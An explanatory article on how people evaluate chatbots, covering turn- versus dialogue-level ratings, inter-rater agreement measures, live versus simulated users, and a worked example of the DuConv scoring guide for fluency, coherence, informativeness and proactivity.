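# Human evaluation of dialogue systems: judging fluency, informativeness, proactivity and goal success over whole conversations

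## What it means to judge a whole conversation

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, in writing or by voice. In a human evaluation, people talk to the program, or read conversations others had with it, and record how well it performs in a form researchers can count. Researchers use the results to compare systems and to find out what a new version does better or worse.

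In earlier studies, raters mostly judged single replies. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) surveyed 20 papers on chatbots published since 2018. In 16 of them, raters read an excerpt from a conversation between people, with one machine-written reply at the end. Raters talked to the system themselves in only two.

But users have whole conversations, and systems that do well on one message can do much worse over several. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 large language models in simulated conversations. Across six tasks, performance was on average 39% lower when the instructions arrived piece by piece than when they came in a single message. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that the most capable models still show this gap, but that its training method brought smaller models back to between 92% and 100% of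 their single-message performance.

### Three kinds of system

The standard for a good conversation depends on the system's purpose. An open-domain system has no fixed task and should be able to talk about anything. If a user writes "I finally finished that enormous novel", the system might answer "Congratulations! Did the ending make up for the slow middle?" The exchange goes well if the user enjoys it and wants to continue.

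A task-oriented system helps users complete a task, such as a booking. If a user says "I need a train to Leeds on Friday morning", it might answer "There is one at 8:15 and one at 9:40. Which would you like?" Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2020) write in *Survey on evaluation methods for dialogue systems* that the ideal task-oriented dialogue satisfies the user's goal in as few interactions as possible, whereas longer dialogues are desirable for systems built for social conversation.

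A target-guided system should steer the conversation towards a topic or outcome that the user usually does not know. Suppose the target is swimming. The user writes "My back hurts from sitting all day", and the system answers "That sounds sore. Would a few lengths at the pool help?" Because nobody told the user there was a target, they cannot report whether the system reached it, but they can report whether the conversation felt natural or pushy, which matters just as much.

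### Good replies in a bad conversation

In an invented example, a user asks for a table for two on Friday, somewhere with vegetarian food. The system answers, "Happy to help. What time suits you?" The user says seven, and the system replies, "The Green Door has a full vegetarian menu. Shall I look for a table there?" The user agrees, and the system says, "Of course. What time would you like to eat?" The user repeats that it is seven. The system then says, "The Green Door only serves steak, so I would suggest Luca's, which has good vegetarian dishes. Shall I try Luca's?" The user agrees again, the system replies, "Sure. What time suits you?", and the user gives up.

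All five replies are polite and grammatical, and each fits the message just before it. But over the whole conversation, the system asks for the time three times, contradicts itself about the Green Door and never books a table.

Raters give a turn-level rating to one system reply, based on the conversation so far, and a dialogue-level rating to the whole conversation after it ends. The two can differ widely when, for example, a system repeats a question, contradicts itself and fails to book the user a table. A careful turn-level rater who has read the earlier messages will notice the repetition and the contradiction, and might score the system's five replies 5, 5, 3, 2 and 2 out of 5. The average of 3.4 looks acceptable, but the user, who left without a table, could reasonably give the conversation a 1. No turn-level rating directly records the failure to book because it isn't contained in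 any single reply.

Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* that a rater who only chooses between two candidate replies at one point in a conversation will not identify a system that repeats itself from turn to turn, which raters strongly dislike. In a pilot study for *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), students held 30-turn conversations with six chatbots of the time and rated each conversation from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two chatbots, which averaged only 1.9 and 1.1, from the main study because these gave reasonable single replies but could not sustain a satisfying conversation.

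A successful conversation can also contain a seriously bad reply. *TD-EVAL* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an expensive Caribbean restaurant in the centre of Cambridge. The database has none, but the system claims to have found one. The user then happens to ask about European food, and the system finds three real restaurants. The conversation scores 100% on two standard automatic measures of task completion, which assess only the finished dialogue. But a language model that scored the false reply on its own gave it 1.33 out of 5.

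Researchers often rate a dialogue by averaging the ratings of its replies. *Soda-Eval* (2024) argues for taking the lowest rating instead, because one critical error is enough to spoil a dialogue. Under that rule, however, most of the dialogues in its data scored 2, so the scores did little to distinguish them. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) trained a model to predict whether people had rated a dialogue as good or bad. The model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.73 with turn-level signals alone and 0.81 when signals about the whole dialogue were added. Ratings of replies therefore carry much, but not all, of the information about a conversation.

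Part of the reason may be how people remember. Psychologists have found that the first and last items in a series affect an overall impression more than those in the middle, and Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, expect the same of conversations. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) indeed found that later turns had more effect on dialogue-level scores.

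For these reasons, some studies ask different questions about single replies and whole dialogues. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020) asked about eight qualities of a reply and ten of a whole dialogue, plus the overall impression of each. Newer work also judges the quality of a conversation separately from its result. *ToolTurns* (2026) scores five aspects of dialogue quality and whether the system fully resolved each of the user's requests, though its judges are language models, not people.

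### Why a reference answer does not replace the rater

Comparing each reply automatically with one that a person actually gave would be cheaper. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, counts the words and word sequences that the two texts share. This works badly when many different replies are acceptable. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give the example of a friend who suggests seeing a movie. The recorded answer declines and proposes something active, while the system's answer accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both are sensible, but they share no words, so the system's answer would score 0. The researchers then had volunteers rate replies from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with several automatic scores. On Twitter conversations, the best word-overlap score had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the human ratings, where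 1 would mean an identical order. On technical help conversations, no score correlated significantly with the ratings. On both kinds of conversation, the ratings from two halves of the group of volunteers correlated at about 0.95. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) found that word-overlap scores did not rank four sources of replies, one of them human, in the same order as people did, and that such scores can correlate negatively with human ratings. Liu and colleagues thought BLEU might do better in narrow tasks, where fewer wordings are acceptable, but they had not tested this.

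### Ratings, comparisons and raters

People usually give their judgements in one of two forms. A Likert rating is a score on a short ordered scale, such as 1 to 5. It is quick to collect, but one person's 4 may be another person's 3. In a pairwise comparison, the rater chooses the better of two replies or two conversations. Smith and colleagues, for example, asked "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Raters don't need to agree on what deserves a 4, but the result is only relative, so the better of two conversations may still be poor. *EthicMind* (2026) used pairwise comparisons for whole dialogues. Several people judged each anonymous pair, could declare a tie, and settled the result by majority vote.

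Many raters are crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit through an online platform and pay for each small task. Participant raters held the conversation themselves, so they know what they wanted and how the exchange felt. Outside raters only read the conversation, but they can reread it, and several of them can judge the same one.

Scores can depend on whether the raters took part in the conversation. In the 2021 study of user responses, averaged turn-level ratings followed the dialogue-level ratings of outside raters reasonably well, but not those of participants. The study's explanation is that participants had spoken with the system and could forget what had happened earlier. Finch and colleagues had students hold and rate 400 conversations, then had outside raters judge the same conversations. A second outside rater judged 100 of these to check agreement.

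### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to measure agreement is to count how often two annotators give the same answer. This can be very misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. The computational linguist Ron Artstein describes a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, of which only about 200 are examples of what the annotators are looking for. If two annotators each marked 200 items with no overlap, they would agree on 98% of the text.

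Chance-corrected agreement removes the part that luck would produce. For two raters, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would give, and a negative value means less than that. Suppose two raters label 100 dialogues as good or bad. Each calls 80 of them good, and they agree on 80. Only one set of counts fits these totals:

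| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: good | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A: bad | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If both raters assigned labels at random at these same rates, they would both say "good" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both say "bad" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Kappa is so much lower than 80% because, as the table shows, rater B agreed with only about half of the 20 "bad" labels from rater A. If each rater had called 50 dialogues good, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

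Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who agree on each dialogue, averaged over all dialogues. Chance agreement is calculated from how often the whole group used each label. Different people can rate different dialogues, which suits crowdwork, but each dialogue needs the same number of ratings.

Krippendorff's alpha drops that last condition and can also account for the size of a disagreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). Observed disagreement is the average distance between ratings of the same dialogue, and expected disagreement is the average distance between any two ratings in the whole collection. In the version described in *krippendorffsalpha*, a software package for the measure, the distance is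 the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. For the table above, alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa.

Weighting disagreements by their squared difference often suits a Likert scale, since two raters who give 4 and 5 hardly disagree. But it assumes that every step on the scale is equally large, which nobody has established for scales with labels such as "good" and "very good". Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, recommend weighted measures for many annotation tasks, but warn that they make the agreement value even harder to interpret.

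### Agreement, validity and sensitivity

Raters can agree closely on a score that isn't useful, so evaluators need to check agreement separately from validity (whether the score measures the quality it is named after) and sensitivity (whether it can detect a real difference between two systems with a given amount of rating).

Raters can agree with each other even when a question doesn't measure the quality it is meant to measure. Finch and Choi found a paper whose "consistency" criterion was whether the reply was fluent and grammatical. Raters may agree almost unanimously on that, but a reader of the results still won't know whether the system contradicts itself.

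A sound measure can also fail to separate systems. Finch and colleagues had raters mark replies that were insulting, hateful or excessively vulgar. The four chatbots in the main study almost never produced such replies, and the label showed no statistically significant difference between any two of them at the 5% level. Insults are still worth checking for, but the label could not help rank those four systems. Reply length, by contrast, would quickly separate a wordy system from a terse one without showing which is better.

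Low agreement between raters does not always prevent a clear comparison of systems. Two raters who often disagree about individual dialogues may still favour the same system after each has judged several hundred.

Validity is the hardest of these to test, because there is no independent record of how coherent or informative a conversation was. Finch and colleagues tested whether each rating from outside raters predicted the overall quality that participants reported. Such a prediction is useful evidence that a criterion matters to users, but it cannot establish that the rating measures the quality it is named after. If raters who enjoyed a conversation also marked its grammar generously, the grammar score would predict overall quality quite well, regardless of how good the grammar was.

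## Where the conversations come from and who rates them

A chatbot's ratings can differ quite a bit depending on how researchers obtain its conversations and who judges them. The cheapest method is to collect single replies to a fixed text, and the most demanding is to release the system to the public.

### Replies to a fixed context

The rater reads an excerpt from a conversation between people, followed by one reply from the system. This costs little, and every system answers the same message.

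But the system never has to continue a conversation from its own replies. Finch and Choi note that this hides repetition, inconsistency, forgetting what the user said, and failure to recover from a misunderstanding.

Some benchmarks for language models script the user's messages and let the system write its own replies. The user therefore cannot object if the system repeats itself. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) call such conversations unnatural and shallow.

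### Live chats with volunteers and crowdworkers

A live chat can reveal all these faults if the participants follow the researchers' instructions. At ConvAI2, a 2018 competition for open-domain chatbots, volunteers talked to the leading entries on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, the organisers' report (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019), describes many of these conversations as senseless, offensive or unrelated to the instructions. One volunteer typed little except "Bye" and gave the chatbot 5 out of 5, while a sensible chat about dogs and ice hockey earned a 4. The organisers had no systematic way to separate the good conversations from the bad, so they discarded all the volunteers' results.

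They chose the winner through a second live evaluation, using paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The worker and the chatbot each received a persona, made up of a few invented facts such as "I like to ski", and the worker had to get to know the other speaker. After four to six turns, the worker rated the conversation from 1 to 4 for enjoyment. Across 100 conversations per system, Lost in Conversation averaged 3.11 and Hugging Face's entry 2.68, while human partners averaged 3.48. Live evaluation had therefore failed only with unpaid, unsupervised volunteers.

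The result puzzled the organisers because Hugging Face had led on every automatic score. They reread a sample of the conversations, and a common complaint was that its chatbot asked too many questions. In 100 conversations, it began a reply with a question word such as "what" or "where" 107 times, compared with 12 times for people. Any one of those questions might look fine to a rater who saw only that reply after a fixed context.

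Live chats are expensive. Dou and colleagues had 107 crowdworkers hold 909 conversations with nine language models, either to solve a maths problem or to write a document. The conversations took more than 20 minutes on average and cost $5.33 each for maths and $6.50 for documents. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, asked workers to send at least ten messages, which took about seven minutes. In three rounds of collection, the researchers set aside between 29% and 43% of the conversations because the workers' ratings failed a consistency check.

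### Length, topic and instructions

Ratings of short conversations can miss faults that become tiresome only over time. In ConvAI2, 86% of the winner's replies were unique, compared with 97% of Hugging Face's and 99% of people's. Dinan and colleagues think users of a deployed system might tire of the repetition, but that it probably didn't affect the ratings because the chats were so short.

Researchers also have to decide who chooses the topic. In the first ConvAI competition, in 2017, each conversation started from a paragraph of an article. *The RLLChatbot* (2018) describes how the judges did not know at first whether they were talking to a person or a chatbot. Not everyone found the articles engaging, so the 2018 competition turned to personal interests. A free choice of topic is closer to how people use an open-domain system, but some systems may then get easier subjects than others.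 In the first round by Ji and colleagues, 84% of the workers who passed the check chose a topic they liked. In another round, the researchers set the topic with an opening statement taken from the chatbot's persona. This makes conversations easier to compare, but it may favour the chatbot by starting on a subject for which it has material.

Dou and colleagues let workers pick a maths problem or document topic that interested them, because random assignments lead to shallow, generic conversations. Before writing a document, workers also answered at least six questions about what they wanted it to contain.

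For task-oriented systems, researchers usually give participants a role, such as a customer who needs a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Participants then know whether they got what they asked for, but they lose nothing if the booking fails, and may be more patient or more careless than a real customer.

Participants who know a target-guided system's target may play along or resist, and they can't report how the steering feels to someone who doesn't expect it.

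### Deployment to real users

In the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for university teams, ordinary customers rated the chatbots. A user who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached one of 15 chatbots at random and was asked for a rating at the end (*Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots*, 2018). Users spent more than 40,000 hours talking to the chatbots in 2017 (*Conversational AI*, 2018).

No research group could pay for that many conversations, and few have a product with millions of users to supply them. By the end of the semi-finals, half the conversations lasted less than 1 minute 35 seconds, so most users had little time to notice that a chatbot forgot or contradicted something.

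Users also rate the whole product, not only the dialogue. The three finalists' average rating rose from 2.77 to 3.45 during the competition, but over the same months Amazon cut its speech recognition errors by nearly a third. Some of the rise may have come from the chatbots mishearing people less often.

Many users never leave a rating, so developers also look at how long people talk and whether they come back. Roller and colleagues warn that these measures can reward bad behaviour. A chatbot that keeps asking for clarification has longer conversations but annoys its users, and one that starts conversations itself will bring more people back, whether or not they appreciate being contacted.

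### Participants, readers and experts

The Alexa Prize also compared two groups of participant raters. More than a thousand Amazon employees volunteered as judges and talked to the same 15 chatbots as ordinary users did. The system again assigned the chatbots at random and did not identify them. The employees' ranking of the chatbots had a correlation of 0.93 with the ordinary users' ranking, but their ratings were 20% lower on average, so one chatbot's score from employees should not be compared with another's from ordinary users. Ji and colleagues say the correlation is hard to interpret because Amazon published neither the data nor the number of judgements behind it. Even with a correlation of 0.93, the two groups could easily rank chatbots of similar quality in a different order.

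Outside raters may also be stricter than participants. After ConvAI2, two annotators from the organising team read a sample of the paid workers' conversations without knowing which system was which:

| Average score (1 to 4) | Lost in Conversation | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who held the chats | 3.29 | 2.8 |
| First reader | 2.78 | 2.47 |
| Second reader | 2.71 | 2 |

Both readers gave lower scores than the workers, but all three preferred the same system.

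Agreement about individual conversations can be much worse. Finch and Choi took 100 conversations from the 2020 Alexa Prize, 20 for each user rating from 1 to 5, and one of the two researchers rated them again. Kappa between this expert and the users was only 0.13, rising to 0.22 when the scores were grouped into low (1 or 2) and high (3 to 5). The expert gave low scores to 56 conversations, compared with 40 for the users. With only one expert, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from reading a conversation instead of taking part in it and how much from that person's taste.

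Only one participant can rate each conversation, so an unusual score may come from that person or from how the conversation went. Dou and colleagues found 186 pairs of workers who had written about the same topic with the same language model. The two workers gave different ratings in 78.5% of the pairs, and their ratings were more than one point apart on a ten-point scale in 41.9%. A study that relies on participant ratings therefore needs many participants for each system.

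The choice of raters depends on what is being evaluated. Participants know how the conversation felt, but experts are better able to notice a false statement that a participant believed.

### Self-chat and the persuasion chatbot

In self-chat, or self-play, one model plays both speakers, and outside raters or an automatic measure score the conversation. The conversations are inexpensive to collect because nobody has to talk to the system. Roller and colleagues report that the results agree with those from human chats for most systems, but not all.

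Sanders, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Proper Evaluation of Automated Conversational Systems*, tested whether people would confirm a gain seen in self-play. Their chatbot, built on a small language model, tries to persuade the user to donate to charity. One version plans ahead by simulating two three-message continuations for each of two possible replies, then choosing the reply with the better predicted outcome. In an earlier self-play study, positive sentiment and intention to donate, both measured automatically, were higher with planning than without (p < 0.05 for both).

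For the new study, 30 students talked to the chatbot, 15 to each version, for 5 to 15 turns. Nobody told them that the chatbot would ask for a donation. Afterwards they answered 19 questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers removed one outlier from each group, which left 14 students in each.

The students found the planning version friendlier (p = 0.036) and more confident (p = 0.050), which fits the self-play result on sentiment. But they were less willing to use it again (p = 0.015). Their answers to the two questions about donating did not differ significantly between versions, so they did not confirm the gain in persuasion, which was the purpose of the system.

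With 28 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect on donations. Testing 19 questions at the 5% level will also produce about one significant result by chance, so the individual results are only suggestive.

It is also unclear why the students did not want to use the planning version again. Sanders and colleagues suspect that it asked for money too aggressively, and some comments support this, but the answers about feeling pressured did not differ significantly. A simpler explanation may be that planning took 5 to 10 seconds per reply, and the students rated the response speed as worse (p < 0.01). Self-play would miss either problem, since delays don't affect a model playing the user and pressure may not either. Sanders and colleagues mention a similar result from an earlier negotiation experiment, in which planning led to more agreements in self-play, but people walked away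 from planning chatbots without a deal more often.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

A simulated user is a separate program that plays the user, usually with its own goal. According to *MirrorBench* (2026), early simulated users followed hand-written rules, while newer ones are language models, which are more flexible but wordy and sometimes slip out of their role. The best versions in *SimulatorArena* cost about $0.10 per conversation, less than 3% of what it costs with human users.

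Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made the most direct comparison. They had 451 people and 31 simulated users talk to the same customer service system about the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The system succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models made it look better than people did. Its conversations with GPT-4o, one of the simulated users, suggest why:

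| Share of the user's turns | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The counts are approximate because they rely on word lists and text patterns. A real customer might just ask for help with a return, but simulated users tended to give all the details at once, which left the system with less information to collect.

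*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users were wordier and more easily satisfied than real ones. In *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated users averaged 3.41 on a ten-point scale of sycophancy towards the chatbot, while real users averaged 1.18. The simulated users' conversations were also less varied, especially about emotional wellbeing, where real conversations varied most.

Simulated users can make a system look worse as well as better than it does with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks spread evenly across six levels of success with simulated users, from 0% to 100%. The simulated average was therefore 50%, close to the 45.2% that the system achieved with people in the United States, but these averages hid large differences. On tasks where the system had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded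 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each task's simulated success rate came from only five runs.

The choice of language model for the simulated user also affected the results. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, switching models raised the same system's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, a difference that could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the system.

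Simulated users also represented some people worse than others. The average gap between real and simulated results was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. With real users, the system succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for the first group and 39.4% for the second. Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone in 62.2% of the real conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Developers who study only simulated failures may never see the misunderstandings that real users bring.

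Giving simulated users more realistic instructions can help. Dou and colleagues gave them profiles of real people's knowledge, preferences or style, and had a language model rate the conversations. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents. The profiles came from real conversations on the same tasks, so someone had to collect those first. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulated user's instructions to correct the faults they had found. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

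Training on real users' messages has also had mixed results. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, UserLM, a model trained this way, came closer to real behaviour. But in the customer service tasks, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 for similarity, against 76.0 for the best model, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

In some settings, people can hardly tell simulated users from real ones. *SWE-Together* (2026) showed four annotators pairs of programming sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. They mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the simulated users' messages are realistic, but it doesn't establish that a system would earn the same score with both kinds of user. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), simulated users spoke much more often than people did, although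 their utterances were about as long.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people check the results on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Researchers should then report whether the ranking of the systems stayed the same.

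## Fluency, coherence and informativeness: the criteria and a complete scoring guide

Raters need to know what to look for in a conversation. Fluency is whether the system's language is well formed and easy to understand. Coherence is whether its replies fit the conversation and do not contradict it. Informativeness is whether the replies contain specific, relevant content, which a stock phrase such as "That sounds like fun" does not. Raters also need to know what separates a 1 from a 2 on each criterion.

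### Leading a conversation about films

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2019) at the Chinese technology company Baidu built chatbots that had to lead a conversation about films, and printed their whole scoring guide in *Proactive Human-Machine Conversation with Explicit Conversation Goals*. In these target-guided systems, each conversation had a goal of the form "start, then topic A, then topic B", where the topics were films or film stars. The system also received a list of facts, for example that Chris Columbus directed a Harry Potter film.

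To train the systems, the researchers paid pairs of people to hold about 30,000 conversations in Chinese, a collection they named DuConv. In each pair, one person led the conversation with the goal and about 17 facts on hand, while the other replied without knowing the goal.

The evaluation compared three systems. The retrieval system picked its replies from existing conversations. The seq2seq (sequence-to-sequence) baseline, a standard neural network of the time, generated its own. The researchers' new generation system also generated its own replies, but had an extra component trained to choose facts the way people had.

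For the turn-level ratings, each system wrote a reply to a fixed context, and three people scored it. For the dialogue-level ratings, volunteers held 100 dialogues with each system, which had to lead them to both topics. Three people also scored these dialogues.

### The scoring guide

At turn level, the raters used four scales:

| Criterion | Bad | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0: hard to understand | 1: has errors but is understandable | 2: fluent and easy to understand |
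| Coherence | 0: irrelevant to the context or contradicts it | 1: relevant overall, but uses some irrelevant facts or leaves a question unanswered | 2: has none of these faults |
| Informativeness | 0: mentions no fact | 1: mentions one fact | 2: mentions more than one fact |
| Proactivity | -1: brings in a new topic unrelated to the context | 0: brings in no new topic | 1: brings in a new topic related to the context |

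Other studies define proactivity quite differently. At dialogue level there were two scales, and the one for coherence is a count of faulty replies, meaning replies that are irrelevant to the earlier conversation or contradict it:

| Score | Goal completion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions neither topic | More than two faulty replies |
| 1 | Mentions topic A or topic B, but the dialogue is very boring and uses fewer than three facts | Two faulty replies |
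| 2 | Mentions both topics and uses at least three different facts | One faulty reply |
| 3 | (not used) | No faulty replies |

One of the printed conversations shows how the guide works. Topic A is the cartoon film *McDull: Rise of the Rice Cooker*, and topic B is Bo Peng, who stars in it. The seq2seq system asks whether the user likes cartoons, then whether they have seen the film. The user hasn't, and asks what it is about. The system replies that the star is Bo Peng.

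Under the guide, that last reply should get 2 for fluency, 1 for coherence because it ignores the question, 1 for informativeness and 1 for proactivity. The whole dialogue has reached both topics, but with only two facts (the genre and the star), so its goal score is 1. Its coherence score is still 3, the maximum, because the dialogue-level scale counts only irrelevant or contradictory replies, and ignoring a question lowers only the turn-level score.

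### Results for the three systems

| Average score | Retrieval | Seq2seq | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency (0 to 2) | 1.93 | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| Turn-level coherence (0 to 2) | 1.41 | 1.89 | 1.61 |
| Informativeness (0 to 2) | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Proactivity (-1 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Goal completion (0 to 2) | 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.22 |
| Dialogue-level coherence (0 to 3) | 1.92 | 2.01 | 2.03 |

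Fleiss' kappa was 0.37 for dialogue-level coherence and above 0.6 for the other five criteria, with a maximum of 0.86. Dialogue-level coherence is probably the hardest to score consistently, because a rater who overlooks one faulty reply in a conversation gives a different score. Fleiss' kappa also ignores how far apart two scores are.

The seq2seq system scored clearly higher than the generation system on turn-level coherence, but the two tied on dialogue-level coherence. This may be partly because the dialogue-level scale doesn't account for unanswered questions. The turn-level scores also came from fixed contexts, while the dialogue-level scores came from volunteers' conversations, which varied.

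### The most fluent system had the least to say

The seq2seq system had a perfect fluency score of 2.00 and the lowest informativeness score, 0.74. Wu and colleagues describe its replies as generic and its strategy as safe. That would explain both scores, because a short stock phrase leaves little room for mistakes and contains no facts.

An evaluator who wanted a single number could therefore get either result. Adding up the four turn-level scores puts seq2seq slightly ahead of the generation system, by 5.49 to 5.45. Without fluency, the generation system leads by 3.58 to 3.49. All three systems were already close to the maximum for fluency, so the criterion said little about which was better, yet including it is enough to change the order. (Gaps this small could also be due to chance.)

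### Informativeness counted facts without checking them

The raters scored informativeness by counting the facts in a reply. Counting facts is easier to do consistently than judging whether a reply is "informative". But even a welcome question about the user's opinion scores 0, while a reply that recites two facts nobody asked for scores 2.

The guide does not tell raters to check whether facts are true, and turn-level coherence penalises irrelevant facts but not false ones. The retrieval system scored higher than seq2seq for informativeness, 0.86 to 0.74, although the researchers say that the knowledge it used was often wrong. In the conversation they print, the system gives a date of birth for Bo Peng that does not appear in the list of facts shown beside it. The scale scores a wrong date above a stock phrase, even though a user who believed the date would be worse off.

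### The goal score also depended on facts

A system that led the user smoothly to both topics still needed three facts for full marks on goal completion. The score therefore combines reaching the goal with informativeness, and the words "very boring" add a third quality, engagement. Some dialogues also fit none of the guide's three descriptions, such as a lively one that uses five facts but only reaches topic A.

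Wu and colleagues published how often each system received each goal score:

| Goal score | Retrieval | Seq2seq | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 14% | 21% |
| 1 | 59% | 26% | 35% |
| 2 | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| Total | 99% | 69% | 99% |

The seq2seq column adds up to only 69% and would give an average of 0.84, not the published 1.14. The 26% is probably a misprint for 56%. With that change, the column adds up to 99%, like the other two, and the average is exactly 1.14. It would also fit the text, which describes seq2seq as having a much higher share of 1s. The researchers have not published this correction, which is inferred from the numbers.

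Seq2seq failed to reach either topic in 14% of its dialogues, compared with 21% for the generation system, though with 100 dialogues each the difference could be chance. The generation system still has the higher average score (1.22 against 1.14) because more of its dialogues scored 2, which requires at least three facts. It used 2.46 facts on average, and seq2seq used 1.51. The difference in average score therefore partly repeats the informativeness result and is not clear evidence of better steering.

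### Twenty-one names for eight qualities

Other researchers use the same words for different things. In the survey by Finch and Choi, 16 of the 20 papers named the criteria their raters used. These papers used 21 names in total, 11 of which appeared in only one paper each. Fluency was the most common, but the nine papers that used it had four different scales: 0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10.

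Finch and Choi compared the definitions behind the names and merged them into eight criteria:

| Merged criterion | Names in the papers | What raters judge |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | Fluency, readability, grammaticality | Replies are free of errors in grammar and meaning |
| Relevance | Relevance, appropriateness, coherence, context coherence, logic, sensibleness | Replies are on topic, given what came just before |
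| Informativeness | Informativeness, specificity, diversity | Replies give specific information that suits the dialogue |
| Emotional understanding | Emotion, empathy | Replies recognise how the user feels and react suitably |
| Engagingness | Engagingness | Replies engage the user and serve the user's aims |
| Consistency | Consistency | Replies do not contradict what is known about the system |
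| Proactivity | Proactivity | Replies move the conversation between topics actively and appropriately |
| Quality | Quality, humanness | The dialogue is satisfying overall |

The two remaining names, correctness and knowledge relevance, applied only to systems that draw on a store of facts, so Finch and Choi left them out of the general list. Correctness was the only one of the 21 that covered whether a statement was true.

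The four papers that measured informativeness defined it differently. One defined it as adding information to the user's message, another as using unusual words and covering several topics, and a third as giving meaningful content related to the message. The fourth, the DuConv evaluation, counted facts. A system could do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so the scores cannot be compared across papers.

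*Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (Liang and Li, 2021) found the same confusion in a larger survey of 105 papers from 2016 to 2020. Together, the papers used more than 27 criteria, and some reported human ratings without defining the criteria. Nearly half of the papers that measured "fluency" defined it as grammar or naturalness instead. Half of the "coherence" criteria were about relevance, consistency or keeping to the context.

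The two surveys disagree about how to standardize these criteria. Finch and Choi treat fluency and grammaticality as one quality, while Liang and Li call it a misuse to define fluency as grammar. Liang and Li's distinction makes sense, because a sentence can be grammatical and still sound unlike anything a person would say. They also group proactivity with informativeness, whereas Finch and Choi keep it separate. The definition given to raters therefore matters more to a reader of the results than the name of the criterion.

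### Which criteria go with a good conversation

Finch and Choi tried out their eight criteria on the 100 Alexa Prize conversations that one of them had rated again. The same expert also scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on the other seven criteria. The table compares conversations with an overall rating of 1 and those with a 4, because the expert gave a 5 to only three conversations:

| Expert's average score for | Expert's overall rating: 1 | Expert's overall rating: 4 | User's overall rating: 1 | User's overall rating: 4 |
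|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.94 | 3.89 | 2.20 | 3.40 |
| Proactivity | 1.64 | 2.93 | 1.95 | 2.25 |
| Informativeness | 2.86 | 4.25 | 2.95 | 3.30 |
| Engagingness | 2.33 | 3.86 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Grammaticality | 5.00 | 4.71 | 4.85 | 4.65 |

Relevance was the criterion most clearly connected with overall quality, whether the expert or the users gave the overall rating. Proactivity was strongly connected with the expert's overall ratings and more weakly with the users', although conversations that users rated 5 overall averaged 2.85 for proactivity.

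All the differences are smaller when the overall rating comes from the user. This could be a halo effect, where a rater's general impression of a conversation affects their score on each criterion. But a difference in taste between the expert and the users would produce the same pattern. Finch and Choi call the findings preliminary because the expert and the users agreed so little.

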